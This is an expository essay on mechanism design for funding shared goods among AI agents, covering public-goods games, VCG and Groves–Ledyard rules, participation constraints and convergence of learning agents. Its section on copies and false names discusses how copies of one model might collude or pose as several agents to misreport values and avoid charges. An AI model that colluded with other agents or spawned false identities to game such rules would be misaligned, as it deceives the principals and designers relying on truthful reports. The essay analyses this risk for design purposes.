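# Mechanism design for public goods among AI agents, and the neglect of multi-agent instruction in AI safety

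## Public goods, mechanisms and learning agents: the basic concepts

A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not they contributed to it, and one member's use doesn't leave less for the rest. Street lighting and clean air are the usual examples. Because members benefit even if they contribute nothing, groups tend to supply too little of a public good. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules to correct such failures. It starts from the outcome a group wants and works back to a procedure under which self-interested members will produce it. Those members have traditionally been people, firms or states, but they can also be AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Using AI agents raises a second problem, which is how a person can communicate to several of them what they should accomplish together.

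Suppose four coding agents work on one program. Each has its own features to write, and all four rely on a test suite, a set of automatic checks that show whether a change has broken something elsewhere. Any agent could spend an hour extending the tests, which would help all four but leave that agent an hour less for its own features. An agent that never adds to the tests still gets the same warnings as the others.

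Something close to this happened in early 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions). No agent directed the others. Each usually picked the next obvious problem, claimed it by writing a small file, and merged its work into the common code. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini himself built the automated checks that stopped this. He also found that language models often write code that duplicates what already exists, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates, and he assigned another to documentation. The example is imperfect because all 16 agents served one person and one goal and had no separate interests to protect, but somebody still had to arrange the shared upkeep.

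### Free-riding and the social dilemma

Economists usually define a public good as one that is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep out those who don't contribute (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*). The test suite is both. Disk space on a shared machine is non-excludable, since every agent can reach it, but it is rival, since agents cannot use space that another has filled. Bergstrom's lecture notes, *Public Goods and Private Goods*, use a wider definition, in which a public good is any social decision that affects more than one person's utility, the measure of how well things go by that person's own standards. Under this definition the temperature of a shared room is a public good, and by the same reasoning so is the day of a meeting.

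Free-riding is enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. It can produce a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. The standard model is the linear public-goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment and puts some part of it into a common pool. The rules multiply the pool by a fixed factor and divide the result equally among all players, and *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) stresses that non-contributors get the same share as everyone else. Hence:

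payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier / n) × total contributions

In an example with four agents, each starts with 10 units and chooses how much to put into a shared pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each unit contributed therefore returns 0.4 to every agent, which economists call the marginal per capita return. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 40 grows to 64 and each agent ends with 16. If none contributes, each keeps its 10. If one agent free-rides while the other three contribute everything, it keeps its 10 and receives 12 from the pool, for a total of 22, while the contributors end with 12 each.

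| Agents contributing 10 | Payoff of a contributor | Payoff of a free-rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

An agent that contributes 10 gets back 4 of it, so it loses 6 whatever the other three do. Withholding the 10 also deprives the other three of 12 in total, so when all four agents withhold, each ends up with 10 instead of 16. The dilemma arises only when the multiplier is between 1 and n. Below 1, the pool destroys value and nobody should contribute. Above n, each unit contributed returns more than a unit to the agent that gave it, so self-interest is enough to motivate contributions. MobLab, a provider of classroom economics games, uses the same formula with three players and a return of 50 cents on the dollar, so a dollar contributed creates $1.50 for the group and costs its giver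 50 cents net.

### The efficient amount

The linear game has an artificial feature. Its hundredth unit is worth as much as its first, so the best total for the group is always everything or nothing. Tests are not like that. The first few dozen catch most of the breakage, and at some point another test is not worth writing. The Samuelson condition, after the economist Paul Samuelson, locates that point: supply the good up to the amount at which the marginal benefits of all members, added together, equal the cost of one more unit. In symbols,

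f₁′(Y) + f₂′(Y) + … + fₙ′(Y) = c

where Y is the amount of the good, fᵢ(Y) is what that amount is worth to agent i in money, fᵢ′(Y) is what a little more would be worth, and c is the cost of a unit. This version assumes that an agent's value for the good does not depend on how much money it has left (economists call such utility quasilinear). In the general version each marginal value becomes a marginal rate of substitution, the amount of private spending the agent would give up for a little more of the good.

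Bergstrom's notes explain the reasoning with two flatmates choosing the size of their flat. If together they would pay more for another square foot than it adds to the rent, the flat is too small, because some split of the extra rent would leave both better off. If they would pay less, both would be better off with a smaller flat and more pocket money. A buyer of a private good like chocolate compares the price with only her own benefit, but for a public good the benefits have to be summed because everyone in the group enjoys the same unit.

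One example in *Public Goods and Private Goods* shows how large the shortfall can be. Two people each value Y units of the good at √Y, and each unit costs 1. The efficient amount is Y = 1, where their marginal values of 1/(2√Y) each sum to the cost. A person who considers only her own benefit stops at Y = 1/4, where her marginal value alone equals the cost. Voluntary payments by both people also total 1/4, since neither gains by adding more. With four such people, the efficient amount rises to 4, while the voluntary amount stays at 1/4. In the linear game, an extreme case of the efficiency condition, the marginal benefits sum to 1.6 against a cost of 1 at every level, so the efficient amount is everything the agents have.

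### Mechanisms and truthful reports

Applying the Samuelson condition requires knowing the agents' marginal values, which are private. An agent's private value is what the good is worth to it, which the agent knows and the decision-maker does not. Asking agents for their values fails when what they pay depends on their answers. Samuelson recognized this in his 1954 article, and a blog post on his work, *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), quotes his remark that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Brooks and Du (2023), in *Robust Mechanisms for the Financing of Public Goods*, describe the free-rider problem as agents behaving as if they valued the good less than they do in order to pay less.

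A mechanism is a rule that turns what agents report or do into a group decision and into payments or rewards. Suppose a test suite costs 10 to build and is worth 12 to one agent and 8 to another. Under one simple mechanism, each agent reports a value, the suite is built if the reports add up to at least 10, and the agents split the cost in proportion to their reports. If both report honestly, they pay 6 and 4. If the first agent reports 2 while the second stays honest, the suite is still built, but the first pays only 2 and the second pays 8. If both report 2, the suite isn't built, even though its total value to them is twice its cost.

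A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The honest reports are not an equilibrium here, because the first agent gains by lowering its report. Reports of 5 and 5 are an equilibrium, because an agent that reported less would lose the suite and one that reported more would only pay more. So are 2 and 8, 7 and 3, and every other pair that adds up to exactly 10 and charges neither agent more than the suite is worth to it. Because each agent's best report depends on the other's and there are many equilibria, two agents that aim for different ones can end up without the suite. *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (Prajapati, 2025) uses Nash equilibrium to formally derive the undersupply of public goods.

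A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. In the linear game, keeping the endowment is a dominant strategy. The cost-sharing rule offers none, so each agent has to guess what the others will do. A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible in economists' terms, if no agent gains by misreporting its value. In the strongest form of truthfulness, honesty is a dominant strategy, so an agent can report its value without considering its rivals. The AI textbook at artint.info lists this ease of use as one of two desirable properties of a mechanism. The other is economic efficiency, which means that the chosen outcome maximises the sum of the agents' utilities.

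The two properties can conflict even when there is no cost to share. In an example from the same textbook, three people state how much they would value meeting on each of three days, and the scheduler picks the day with the highest total. Alice values Monday at 0, Tuesday at 8 and Wednesday at 10. If everyone reports honestly, the totals are 14, 19 and 16, so Tuesday wins. If Alice claims that Tuesday is worth only 2 to her, its total falls to 13 and the meeting moves to Wednesday. She gains 2, but the true total value to the group falls by 3. Payment rules that charge agents for their effect on others can remove the incentive to misreport.

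Designers sometimes settle for a Bayes Nash equilibrium, a weaker requirement than dominant strategies. In such an equilibrium, each agent's rule for acting on its private information is best on average, given how the others act and what it believes about them. This requirement lets economists achieve more, but Brooks and Du point out that the best mechanism then depends on what the agents believe about one another, which a designer rarely knows in detail.

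### Three kinds of agent

All these definitions assume an agent that has a fixed measure of what it wants and can work out its best choice. Economists call such an agent rational. In the four-player game, a rational agent computes the loss of 6 and keeps its endowment in the first round.

If a reinforcement learner gets there, it does so by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward from its environment or its designer, and shifts toward actions that have earned high rewards. It need not know the rules of the game or that other players exist. But experience can mislead it. Suppose the learner contributes in a round when the other three also contribute, and earns 16, then keeps its endowment in a round when nobody contributes, and earns 10. Contributing looks better by 6, but in each round it was 6 worse than keeping the endowment. More rounds would correct the mistake if the other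 players kept behaving the same way, but in a group of learners, their behaviour is changing too.

A language-model agent is an AI system built on a large language model that takes actions and exchanges messages. Its task usually reaches it in words, and it often has no explicit payoff. Developers train many such models partly by reinforcement learning, so the line between language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents is blurred. The difference still matters a good deal in use, because rephrasing a request can change a language-model agent's choice, whereas a rational agent's choice changes only when its payoffs or information change. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin's account of experiments with hundreds of agents at the coding-tool company Cursor, concludes that prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving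 codebases*, reports that the instruction to generate "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 produced much more ambitious behaviour. These are an engineer's observations, without controlled trials behind them, but they are a reason to check whether a theorem about rational agents holds for language models before applying it to them.

### Delegation and instruction

An AI agent normally acts for somebody. That person or institution is its principal, and it matters how many principals and how many AI systems there are. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort the cases into four, always naming the humans first:

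- single/single: one principal delegates to one AI system, like a programmer with one coding assistant;
- single/multi: one principal delegates to several systems, as Carlini did with his 16 agents;
- multi/single: several principals share one system, for instance government departments with a common planning tool;
- multi/multi: several principals delegate to several systems, as rival firms do when their trading programs meet on a stock exchange.

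An institution can count as a "single" principal if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. When an institution meets this condition has been described as an open research question. The number of AI systems is also not fixed, since the same software can usefully be viewed as several interacting systems or as one composite system.

Critch and Krueger distinguish three human capabilities needed for delegating to AI systems. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command when the first two fail, by shutting the system down if necessary. Instruction includes source code, training data and feedback during use, as well as typed commands, provided that they steer the system's behaviour. Multi-agent instruction means conveying to several AI systems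 what they should do so that their combined behaviour serves the principal, which may take more than giving each system a good instruction.

In multi/multi delegation, the public-goods problem can appear in its textbook form. The principals value the shared good differently and each would like the others to pay, so their agents have conflicting goals too. A single principal seems better placed, since she can give all her agents the same goal. But she usually divides the work among them and may reward or check each one on its own part, and telling each agent to do its own job does not by itself provide the shared good. If the four agents in the linear game each faithfully follow an instruction to maximise their own payoff, they end up with 10 each, whereas they would have got 16 each by following an instruction to maximise the group's total.

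Lin's experiments suggest that a shared goal may not be enough either. The Cursor agents were building a web browser, and in the first version they had equal roles and chose their own work using a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three, mostly because they were waiting for one another to release locks on that file. Replacing the locks with a looser scheme reduced the delay, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. This was not necessarily free-riding, since the agents had no private payoff to protect and caution alone would produce the same pattern. In Lin's final design, one planning agent was responsible for the entire task and wrote no code, while the workers knew only their own assignments.

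## Payment rules that make truthful reporting the best choice

In the meeting example, Alice gained 2 by understating how well Tuesday suited her, while the other two people lost a total of 5. She benefited from lying because she bore none of their loss. Between 1961 and 1973, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payment rules that charge each agent for its report's effect on everyone else. Economists call these rules VCG mechanisms, after the three surnames.

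### Reports, decision, charge

Suppose a group has to decide on a project and has already agreed how it would split the cost. An agent's net value is what the project is worth to it minus its share of the cost, and it is negative for an agent that would rather do without. A Groves mechanism, as Green and Laffont define it in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (1979), then works in three steps:

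1. Each agent i reports a net value wᵢ, which may differ from its true net value vᵢ.
2. The project goes ahead if the reports add up to zero or more.
3. If the project goes ahead, agent i receives the sum of the other agents' reports plus a term hᵢ. If it doesn't, agent i receives hᵢ alone. A negative amount is a charge.

The term hᵢ can be any function of the other agents' reports, but it must not depend on agent i's own report. Each choice of hᵢ gives a different Groves mechanism.

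To see why truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, write R for the sum of the other agents' reports. Agent i's payoff is vᵢ + R + hᵢ if the project goes ahead and hᵢ if it doesn't. Agent i cannot change R or hᵢ, so its report affects its payoff only by changing the decision, and it prefers the project exactly when vᵢ + R is zero or more. The rule approves the project when wᵢ + R is zero or more, so a truthful report always produces the decision that agent i prefers, whether or not the other agents are honest.

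The sum vᵢ + R is the whole group's welfare if the others' reports are true. Each agent's payoff is therefore total welfare plus or minus a term it cannot affect, so an agent that increases its own payoff also increases the group's welfare. Difference rewards in reinforcement learning use the same idea without money. The proof assumes that a unit of payment matters to the agent as much as a unit of benefit from the project. A charge in compute credits, for instance, works only if losing a credit is as bad for the agent or its principal as losing a unit of that benefit. The proof also assumes that agents can work out their best choice. Only experiments can show whether learning agents find that choice, or whether language models recognise it in a truthful auction.

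With hᵢ set to zero, the rule can pay out large sums. Clarke's version, the pivotal rule, sets hᵢ so that no agent ever receives money. Agent i pays nothing unless its report changes the decision from the one that the other agents' reports would have produced alone. If it does, agent i is pivotal and pays the net loss that the change imposes on the others.

Suppose a project costs 30, and agents A, B and C would each pay 10. They value it at 20, 8 and 5, so their net values are +10, −2 and −5. These add up to +3, so the project goes ahead.

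| Agent | Value | Net value | Sum of the others' reports | Charge | Final gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | +10 | −7 | 7 | +3 |
| B | 8 | −2 | +5 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 5 | −5 | +8 | 0 | −5 |

Only A is pivotal, because B and C would have rejected the project without A. A pays its cost share of 10 and a charge of 7, and comes out 3 ahead. Any report of 7 or more would have given A the same result, and a lower one would have stopped the project and lost A its gain of 3. B would like to stop the project, but to do so it would have to report less than −5, which would make it pivotal, and it would then pay 5 to avoid a loss of 2. C would have to pay 8 to avoid a loss of 5.

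### What happens to the money

Redistributing A's charge of 7 among the agents brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose the three agents split it equally. If C reports −6 instead of −5, the project still goes ahead, but A's charge rises to 8 and C's share rises from 2.33 to 2.67. B has the same reason to exaggerate. If B reports −4 and C reports −7, the total is −1 and a worthwhile project does not go ahead.

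So the 7 has to leave the group, or at least go somewhere that these agents' reports can't influence. The project creates 3 of net value but the rule takes away 7, so the three agents together end up 4 worse off than if nobody had proposed the project. The decision is efficient only if the money is useful to someone else, so Green and Laffont add an artificial agent, such as a government, that absorbs the surplus or covers the deficit.

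A cleverer choice of hᵢ doesn't help. Green and Laffont had already shown that every rule which always takes the efficient decision and makes truth a dominant strategy is equivalent to a Groves mechanism. They, Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker had also proved that no such rule can balance its budget for every set of reports. With two agents, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to see why. Let each agent's net value be +1 or −1. For the payments to cancel, h₁ + h₂ must equal −2 when both agents report +1, and 0 for each of the other three pairs of reports. Now add up the requirements for the pair (+1, +1) and the pair (−1, −1):

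h₁(+1) + h₂(+1) + h₁(−1) + h₂(−1) = −2

The two mixed pairs, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), contain the same four terms, and their requirements add up to 0, so no choice of h₁ and h₂ can satisfy both.

Some of the money can still be returned to the agents, provided that each agent's refund depends only on the others' reports. With three agents, the best such rule guarantees two-thirds of the welfare the group would have if everyone were honest and no money left the group. For large groups, the best known guarantee used to approach one half, unless the designer assumed that values had limited precision. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) gives a rule for arbitrary values whose guarantee approaches 100% of that welfare as the group grows. To set an agent's refund, the rule must estimate how far the reported total falls short of the project's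 cost without using that agent's own report. It uses reports drawn from the other agents in place of the missing report, estimates the error this causes, then estimates the error in that estimate, and so on for m rounds.

The convergence is extremely slow. The error after m rounds is at most the average report divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, and the proof uses about half of log₂ n rounds for n agents. A million agents therefore get ten rounds and an error of up to about a third of the average report, and the surcharge that protects the rule against a deficit can double the loss. By these bounds, the older guarantee of one half is still better at that size. The theorem resolves a question open since 2012, but it is not much use yet for a group of fifty agents.

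Those guarantees hold for the worst possible set of values, and results in typical cases are much better. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) assumes that agents draw their values at random from a distribution that depends on a shared shock. Under that assumption, the surplus from the pivotal rule goes to zero in probability as the group grows, because hardly anyone in a big group is pivotal and so hardly anyone pays a charge.

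In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet proposed an alternative that balances the budget exactly, but makes truthful reporting only a Bayes Nash equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. Their rule pays each agent the expected value of its report to the others, rather than the value calculated from their actual reports. That payment depends only on the agent's own report, so the other agents can fund it without distorting their own incentives.

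In an example with two agents, each has a net value for the project of +3 or −1 with equal probability, and the project goes ahead if their reported values total zero or more. An agent that reports +3 guarantees the project, which is worth an average of 1 to the other agent, so it receives 1. An agent that reports −1 lets the other decide, which is worth an average of 1.5 to the other, so it receives 1.5. Each payment comes from the other agent, so no money leaves the pair. An agent whose true value is +3 expects 3 + 1 = 4 from reporting truthfully and 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 from reporting −1. An agent whose true value is −1 expects 1 from reporting truthfully and 0 from reporting +3. These figures leave out what the agent pays the other, which doesn't depend on its own report.

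But truthful reporting can stop being the best choice when an agent learns more about the other's value. If an agent with a value of +3 finds out that the other also has +3, it can report −1, still get the project, and collect 1.5 instead of 1. Lying is the better choice whenever it thinks the probability that the other has +3 is above five in six. Hellwig proves that with more than two agents, no rule that treats them all alike can produce efficient decisions, balance the budget and keep truthful reporting the best choice when the distribution of values changes. This should worry designers of rules for AI agents, because the agents may have read far more about one another than the designers have.

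### Agents that can refuse to take part

An agent can also lose out under the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet rule, as B and C did in the three-agent example. In the two-agent case, each agent pays the other 1.25 on average. Before the agents learn their values, each can expect to gain 1.25 from joining. Once an agent knows that its value is −1, it expects to lose 0.25 and would rather stay out. An operator that enrols its agents before giving them tasks can therefore get agreement from agents that would refuse if they already knew their value was −1.

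If every agent must be willing to take part after it knows its value, the group can't impose equal cost shares. It can instead charge each agent the smallest value that agent could have reported with the project still going ahead, given the others' reports. For the same project, A pays 30 − 13 = 17, B pays 30 − 25 = 5, and C pays 30 − 28 = 2. Each agent gains 3, so all three are willing to take part, but the payments total only 24, which is 6 short of the project's cost of 30.

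The gap generally widens in larger groups. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if the cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, the probability of supplying the good falls to zero under every rule that is truthful, voluntary and self-financing. This holds even when everybody knows the good is worth having. Hellwig showed in 2003 that if the cost stays fixed as the group grows, the gap disappears in the limit. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) places the boundary between these results where the cost grows like the square root of the number of agents.

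The total of n independent values typically strays from its average by an amount proportional to √n, so the chance that a given agent tips the decision is roughly proportional to 1/√n. An agent that is unlikely to tip the decision has little reason to report a high value, so the rule can collect very little from it. The amount collected per agent shrinks roughly in proportion to that chance, which is why total revenue from n agents grows like √n. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 raises only about ten times as much money.

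Below the boundary, Xi and Xie offer a family of rules that they call adjusted mean-thresholding mechanisms. The simplest one supplies the good when

V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ ≥ nμ + αₙ

where the Vs are the reported values, μ is the average value that the designer expects, and αₙ is a negative number. Each agent pays the lowest value that would have kept the project going. If αₙ is very negative, the good is almost always supplied, but agents are almost never pivotal and the money runs short. If αₙ is too close to zero, the money comes in but the rule turns down too many good projects. The workable range for the size of αₙ is between √n and √(n log n). If the cost grows more slowly than √n, the expected payments cover it once the group is large enough, and welfare approaches the best possible. The designer needs to know only the average value and not the whole distribution.

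The type of public good that AI agents share therefore affects whether they can fund it voluntarily. A test suite costs about the same to write however many agents use it, so voluntary funding has a better chance of working. A system that monitors every agent's actions costs more with each agent added, and voluntary funding for this kind of good collapses.

The pessimistic result holds even when the designer doesn't know the distribution of values. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) studies a profit-maximising firm that guards against bad cases, starting with the worst and working upward. Each agent has either a high or a low value. If the cost per head stays constant as the group grows, the firm is likely to supply the public good only when nearly every agent has a high value. The same approach produces efficient outcomes for a private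 good, because the firm can refuse a buyer who won't pay.

These results all assume that values are independent or unknown to the designer, and that agents may refuse to take part. When values are correlated, other mechanisms can use the correlation to get truthful reports and an efficient outcome, but the designer must know exactly how the values are correlated, which is a demanding requirement. I think the right to refuse matters more in practice and is also more likely to fail for AI agents. In Hellwig's limiting case, with infinitely many agents, an equal split of the cost is enough, because no single report affects the decision or the payment. A company that runs all the agents can impose this split, but agents that belong to different companies can leave.

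### Building part of the good

Agents can also keep truthfulness, voluntary participation and a balanced budget if they give up on efficiency. Cheng, Deng and Quan (2025), in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Crowdfunding of Public Goods*, let the group build a fraction of the good, which gives every agent the same fraction of its full value. The provider caps each agent's bid in advance. For two agents with bids b₁ and b₂, a full cost of c, and caps that exceed c by s in total, the amount invested is

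f = (c / s) × (b₁ + b₂ − c)

or zero if the bids fall short of c. Agent 1 pays (b₁² − (c − b₂)²) / 2s, or zero if that is negative, and agent 2 pays the mirror image.

Let the full cost and each cap be 10, so that s is also 10. If the agents value the finished good at 8 and 6 and bid honestly, the investment is 4, and they get 40 per cent of the good. Agent 1 pays 2.4 and agent 2 pays 1.6, which covers the investment exactly and leaves each agent with a gain of 0.8. If agent 1 bids 7 or 9 instead of 8, its gain drops to 0.75. The finished good would have been worth 14 to the agents at a cost of 10, a combined gain of 4, but under this rule they gain only 1.6 between them. Cheng and colleagues prove that no truthful and voluntary rule in their two-agent setting raises a higher expected investment, so a designer who wants more investment has to relax one of the conditions.

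Brooks and Du relax truthfulness by letting agents submit bids that needn't equal their values. In their proportional cost-sharing mechanism, total spending rises with the sum of the bids at a diminishing rate, and each agent pays in proportion to its bid. When total bids are low, an agent that cut its bid would reduce spending sharply and lose a lot of the good. The mechanism guarantees some welfare whatever the agents know about one another and whichever equilibrium they reach, but only if a unit of spending is worth at least a unit to the average agent. In the four-agent linear game it is worth 0.4, and Brooks and Du show that in such cases, under some patterns of private information, no voluntary mechanism achieves more than a negligible gain.

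### Two agents against the rule

The proofs so far cover only an agent that lies alone. Suppose three agents face a project with net values of −10, +2 and +3. The total is −5, so the project should fail, and it does if all three report honestly. If only the agent with +3 lies and reports +20, the project goes ahead, but that agent is pivotal and pays 8 for a project worth 3 to it. If both supporters report +20, the project goes ahead and neither is pivotal, because the other's +20 would outweigh the −10 on its own. Neither supporter pays anything, so they gain 5 between them, while the opponent loses 10.

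What restrains the supporters is that they may not know how strongly the opponent objects:

| Opponent's report | Decision when both supporters report +20 | Charge to each supporter | Supporters' joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Goes ahead | 0 | +5 |
| −25 | Goes ahead | 5 | −5 |
| −50 | Rejected | 0 | 0 |

A bigger lie would get the project approved against stronger opposition, but it would also expose the supporters to bigger charges if they misjudged. Green and Laffont make the same point with values of −3, +1 and +1. They prove that no rule that makes efficient decisions and makes truthful reporting best for each individual can also resist coalitions, even if all coalitions must be of one fixed size.

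They also argue that the damage may be limited. In a large population, the best joint lie is for each member to report the coalition's entire value as its own, so agents that collude without talking have to guess how many of them there are. Members can also free-ride on the coalition. If the supporter with +2 goes back to telling the truth, it still gets the project for free, while its partner is left with the charge of 8. The gain per member also shrinks towards zero as the population grows, if the coalition is smaller than the square root of the population. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for VCG auctions, finding serious damage only from large coalitions.

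People seem to find it hard to collude without talking. Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012), in *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, tested the pivotal rule in a laboratory with groups whose members knew everyone's preferences and could collude through a simple joint lie. Few did so until the experimenters let them talk.

### Copies and false names

Most of these restraints are weaker when the agents are copies of one model. The best joint lie is the same for every member, and copies with the same instructions are likely to give the same answer even without coordinating. A copy that knows how many others there are doesn't have to guess the size of the coalition. It also has little reason to expect its partner to go back to the truth while it keeps lying, if the reasoning that leads one to lie also leads the other to lie. Coalitions of copies can also be large. In a market of 10,000 agents,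 Green and Laffont's reassurance covers groups of fewer than 100, and a popular model could easily account for thousands of the agents.

This argument concerns what copies could do and is not evidence that they have done it. Similarity between copies can also support truthful reporting, since a model trained to report honestly would do so in all its copies.

Collusion is harder to prevent when agents share information. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) describes a VCG variant that resists collusion as long as no agent can base its report on another agent's actual value. In one of its examples, three agents each have a value of 10 or −6. If they pool what they know, they can all report −6 when at most one of them has a value of 10, and all report 10 otherwise. The decision is always the right one, so someone watching only the decisions wouldn't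 notice the collusion, but it earns every agent a payment of 1 or 3 each time. Copies of an agent that read the same files or can see one another's logs could end up sharing information this way without intending to collude.

A single agent can play the same trick by pretending to be several. Suppose an agent with a net value of +5 faces an opponent with −10. Under one name, the agent would be charged 10 for forcing the project through. Under two names that each report +20, it pays nothing, so a second name would have to cost more than 5 to deter it. Computer scientists call the extra names Sybils, and a mechanism is Sybil-proof if an agent never does better with extra names than with one. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) lists VCG among the mechanisms that fail when new names are free. In the model of *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism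 for funding public excludable goods* (2023), one name already gives full access to the good, so the only reason to add more is to change the payments. Starting another copy of a program is much quicker than getting the documents and bank accounts a person needs to invent a second identity.

*Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) treats the problem of one buyer posing as many as the dual of the problem of many buyers acting as one. With copies of a model, it can be hard to tell which is happening. Twenty copies working for one company might count as twenty colluding agents or as one agent with nineteen false names, and the pivotal rule fails in the same way under either description.

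Green and Laffont point out that if the designer knows which agents form a coalition, the rule can treat that coalition as a single agent. If the two supporters were merged into one agent with a value of +5, that agent would again have to pay 10 to force the project through. When one company runs all the copies, registering them under that company's name would merge them. It is much less clear what to do when the same model works for a thousand different companies. The companies have separate interests, so merging their agents would take away each company's right to report its own value. But counting the agents separately assumes that they act independently, which copies of one model may not do.

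## Whether learning agents settle on the intended outcome

The proofs behind these payment rules assume that agents know their best report, but learning agents have to find it while the others are changing theirs too. Suppose four agents each see that last round's total was 4 tests short, and each adds 4. The new total is 12 too many. If each then cuts its contribution by 12, the next total is 36 short. Each agent made a sensible correction, assuming the others would not change their contributions. The agents may therefore never reach an efficient equilibrium, even if one exists.

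### The Groves–Ledyard rule

The mechanism that economists have studied most closely for this problem is one that Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published in 1977. It doesn't ask agents for their values. Each agent i submits a request xᵢ, the amount of the good that it wants to add to what the others have asked for. A request can be negative. The group supplies the total of the requests, y, at a cost of c per unit, and agent i pays

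c × y / n + (γ / 2) × [ ((n − 1) / n) × (xᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ² ]

where μᵢ is the average of the other agents' requests and σᵢ² is the sample variance of those requests. The agent therefore pays an equal share of the cost and a penalty for departing from the others' average, minus a refund. The designer chooses γ, which sets the weight of the penalty. The refund depends only on what the others requested, and its purpose is to balance the budget. With three or more agents, the refunds add up to exactly the same amount as the penalties for every possible set of requests, whether or not the agents are in equilibrium.

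In equilibrium, each agent has raised its request to the point where a little more of the good is worth what it would cost that agent:

fᵢ′(y) = c / n + γ × ((n − 1) / n) × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

Adding these equations removes γ, because the agents that request more than the others' average exactly offset those that request less. The result is f₁′(y) + … + fₙ′(y) = c, which is the Samuelson condition. The penalty works like a personal price. An agent that values the good highly requests more than the others do and pays more for each extra unit.

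Green and Laffont's impossibility result still applies, so the mechanism can't have every desired property. It lacks a dominant strategy, since an agent's best request depends on what the others request. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, also point out that taking part can leave an agent worse off. In their experiment, one of the five participants loses 1 for every unit of the good. At the efficient amount of 5 units, that participant loses 5 and also pays a cost share of 5.

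### When the requests settle down

Suppose an agent values the good at A·y − B·y², so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. When another agent asks for one more unit, the good becomes more plentiful, which lowers the value of a further unit by 2B. But the others' average also rises, which lowers the penalty on a further unit by γ/n. The gain from requesting a little more therefore changes by

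γ/n − 2B

If this is negative, the agent cuts its own request when others raise theirs. If it is positive, the requests reinforce each other. The changeover comes at γ = 2nB. Writing Sᵢ for the total of the other agents' requests, agent i's best request is

xᵢ = [A − c/n + (γ/n − 2B) × Sᵢ] / [2B + γ(n − 1)/n]

Take four identical agents with A = 9 and B = 1, and a good that costs 4 per unit. The efficient total is 4, so in equilibrium each agent requests 1, whatever the value of γ. Suppose they all start by requesting 2, and in every later round each agent makes its best reply to the others' requests from the previous round.

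| γ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.91 | 4.64 | −5.96 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.72 |

With γ at 1, each correction is nearly twice as large as the error, so the agents overshoot and move further from the equilibrium each round. At γ = 8, which is 2nB here, each agent's best request doesn't depend on the others' requests, and the agents reach the equilibrium at once. Higher values also lead to the equilibrium, but γ = 100 removes only a tenth of the error in each round. Chen and Plott mention a theoretical suggestion that a very large penalty would make the process stop responding, and the slow convergence in the bottom row is a mild case of this.

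With γ = 4, the requests converge even though they don't reinforce each other. Requests converge whenever each agent's reactions to all the others add up to less than one for one, because errors then shrink whatever their direction. Mathematicians call this kind of adjustment a contraction. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, gives the condition for the Groves–Ledyard rule as γ > B × n(n − 2)/(n − 1) for every agent, which is about 2.67 in this example. He shows that the same condition also guarantees convergence when agents respond to the average of several past rounds.

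Whether agents converge can depend as much on their memory as on the rule. If the four agents with γ = 1 reply to the average of the previous two rounds instead of the last round alone, the swings shrink by about 2 per cent a round. A designer who knows only the payments therefore can't tell whether those agents will converge.

### Supermodularity

Supermodularity is the usual candidate for a condition that works for many kinds of learner. *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations* (Chen, 2002) describes a supermodular game as one in which a player's gain from raising its own strategy increases when its rivals raise theirs, though the formal definition also allows the gain to stay the same. If a strategy consists of several numbers, raising one must not reduce the gain from raising another. In the Groves–Ledyard rule with quadratic values, a strategy is a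 single request, so the condition is γ ≥ 2nB for every agent.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that learners in a supermodular game end up between the lowest and highest Nash equilibria, provided they eventually drop any strategy that does worse than some alternative against everything their rivals have done recently. If there is only one equilibrium, they converge to it. The result covers Bayesian learners and agents that play the best reply to either the last round or the whole history of play.

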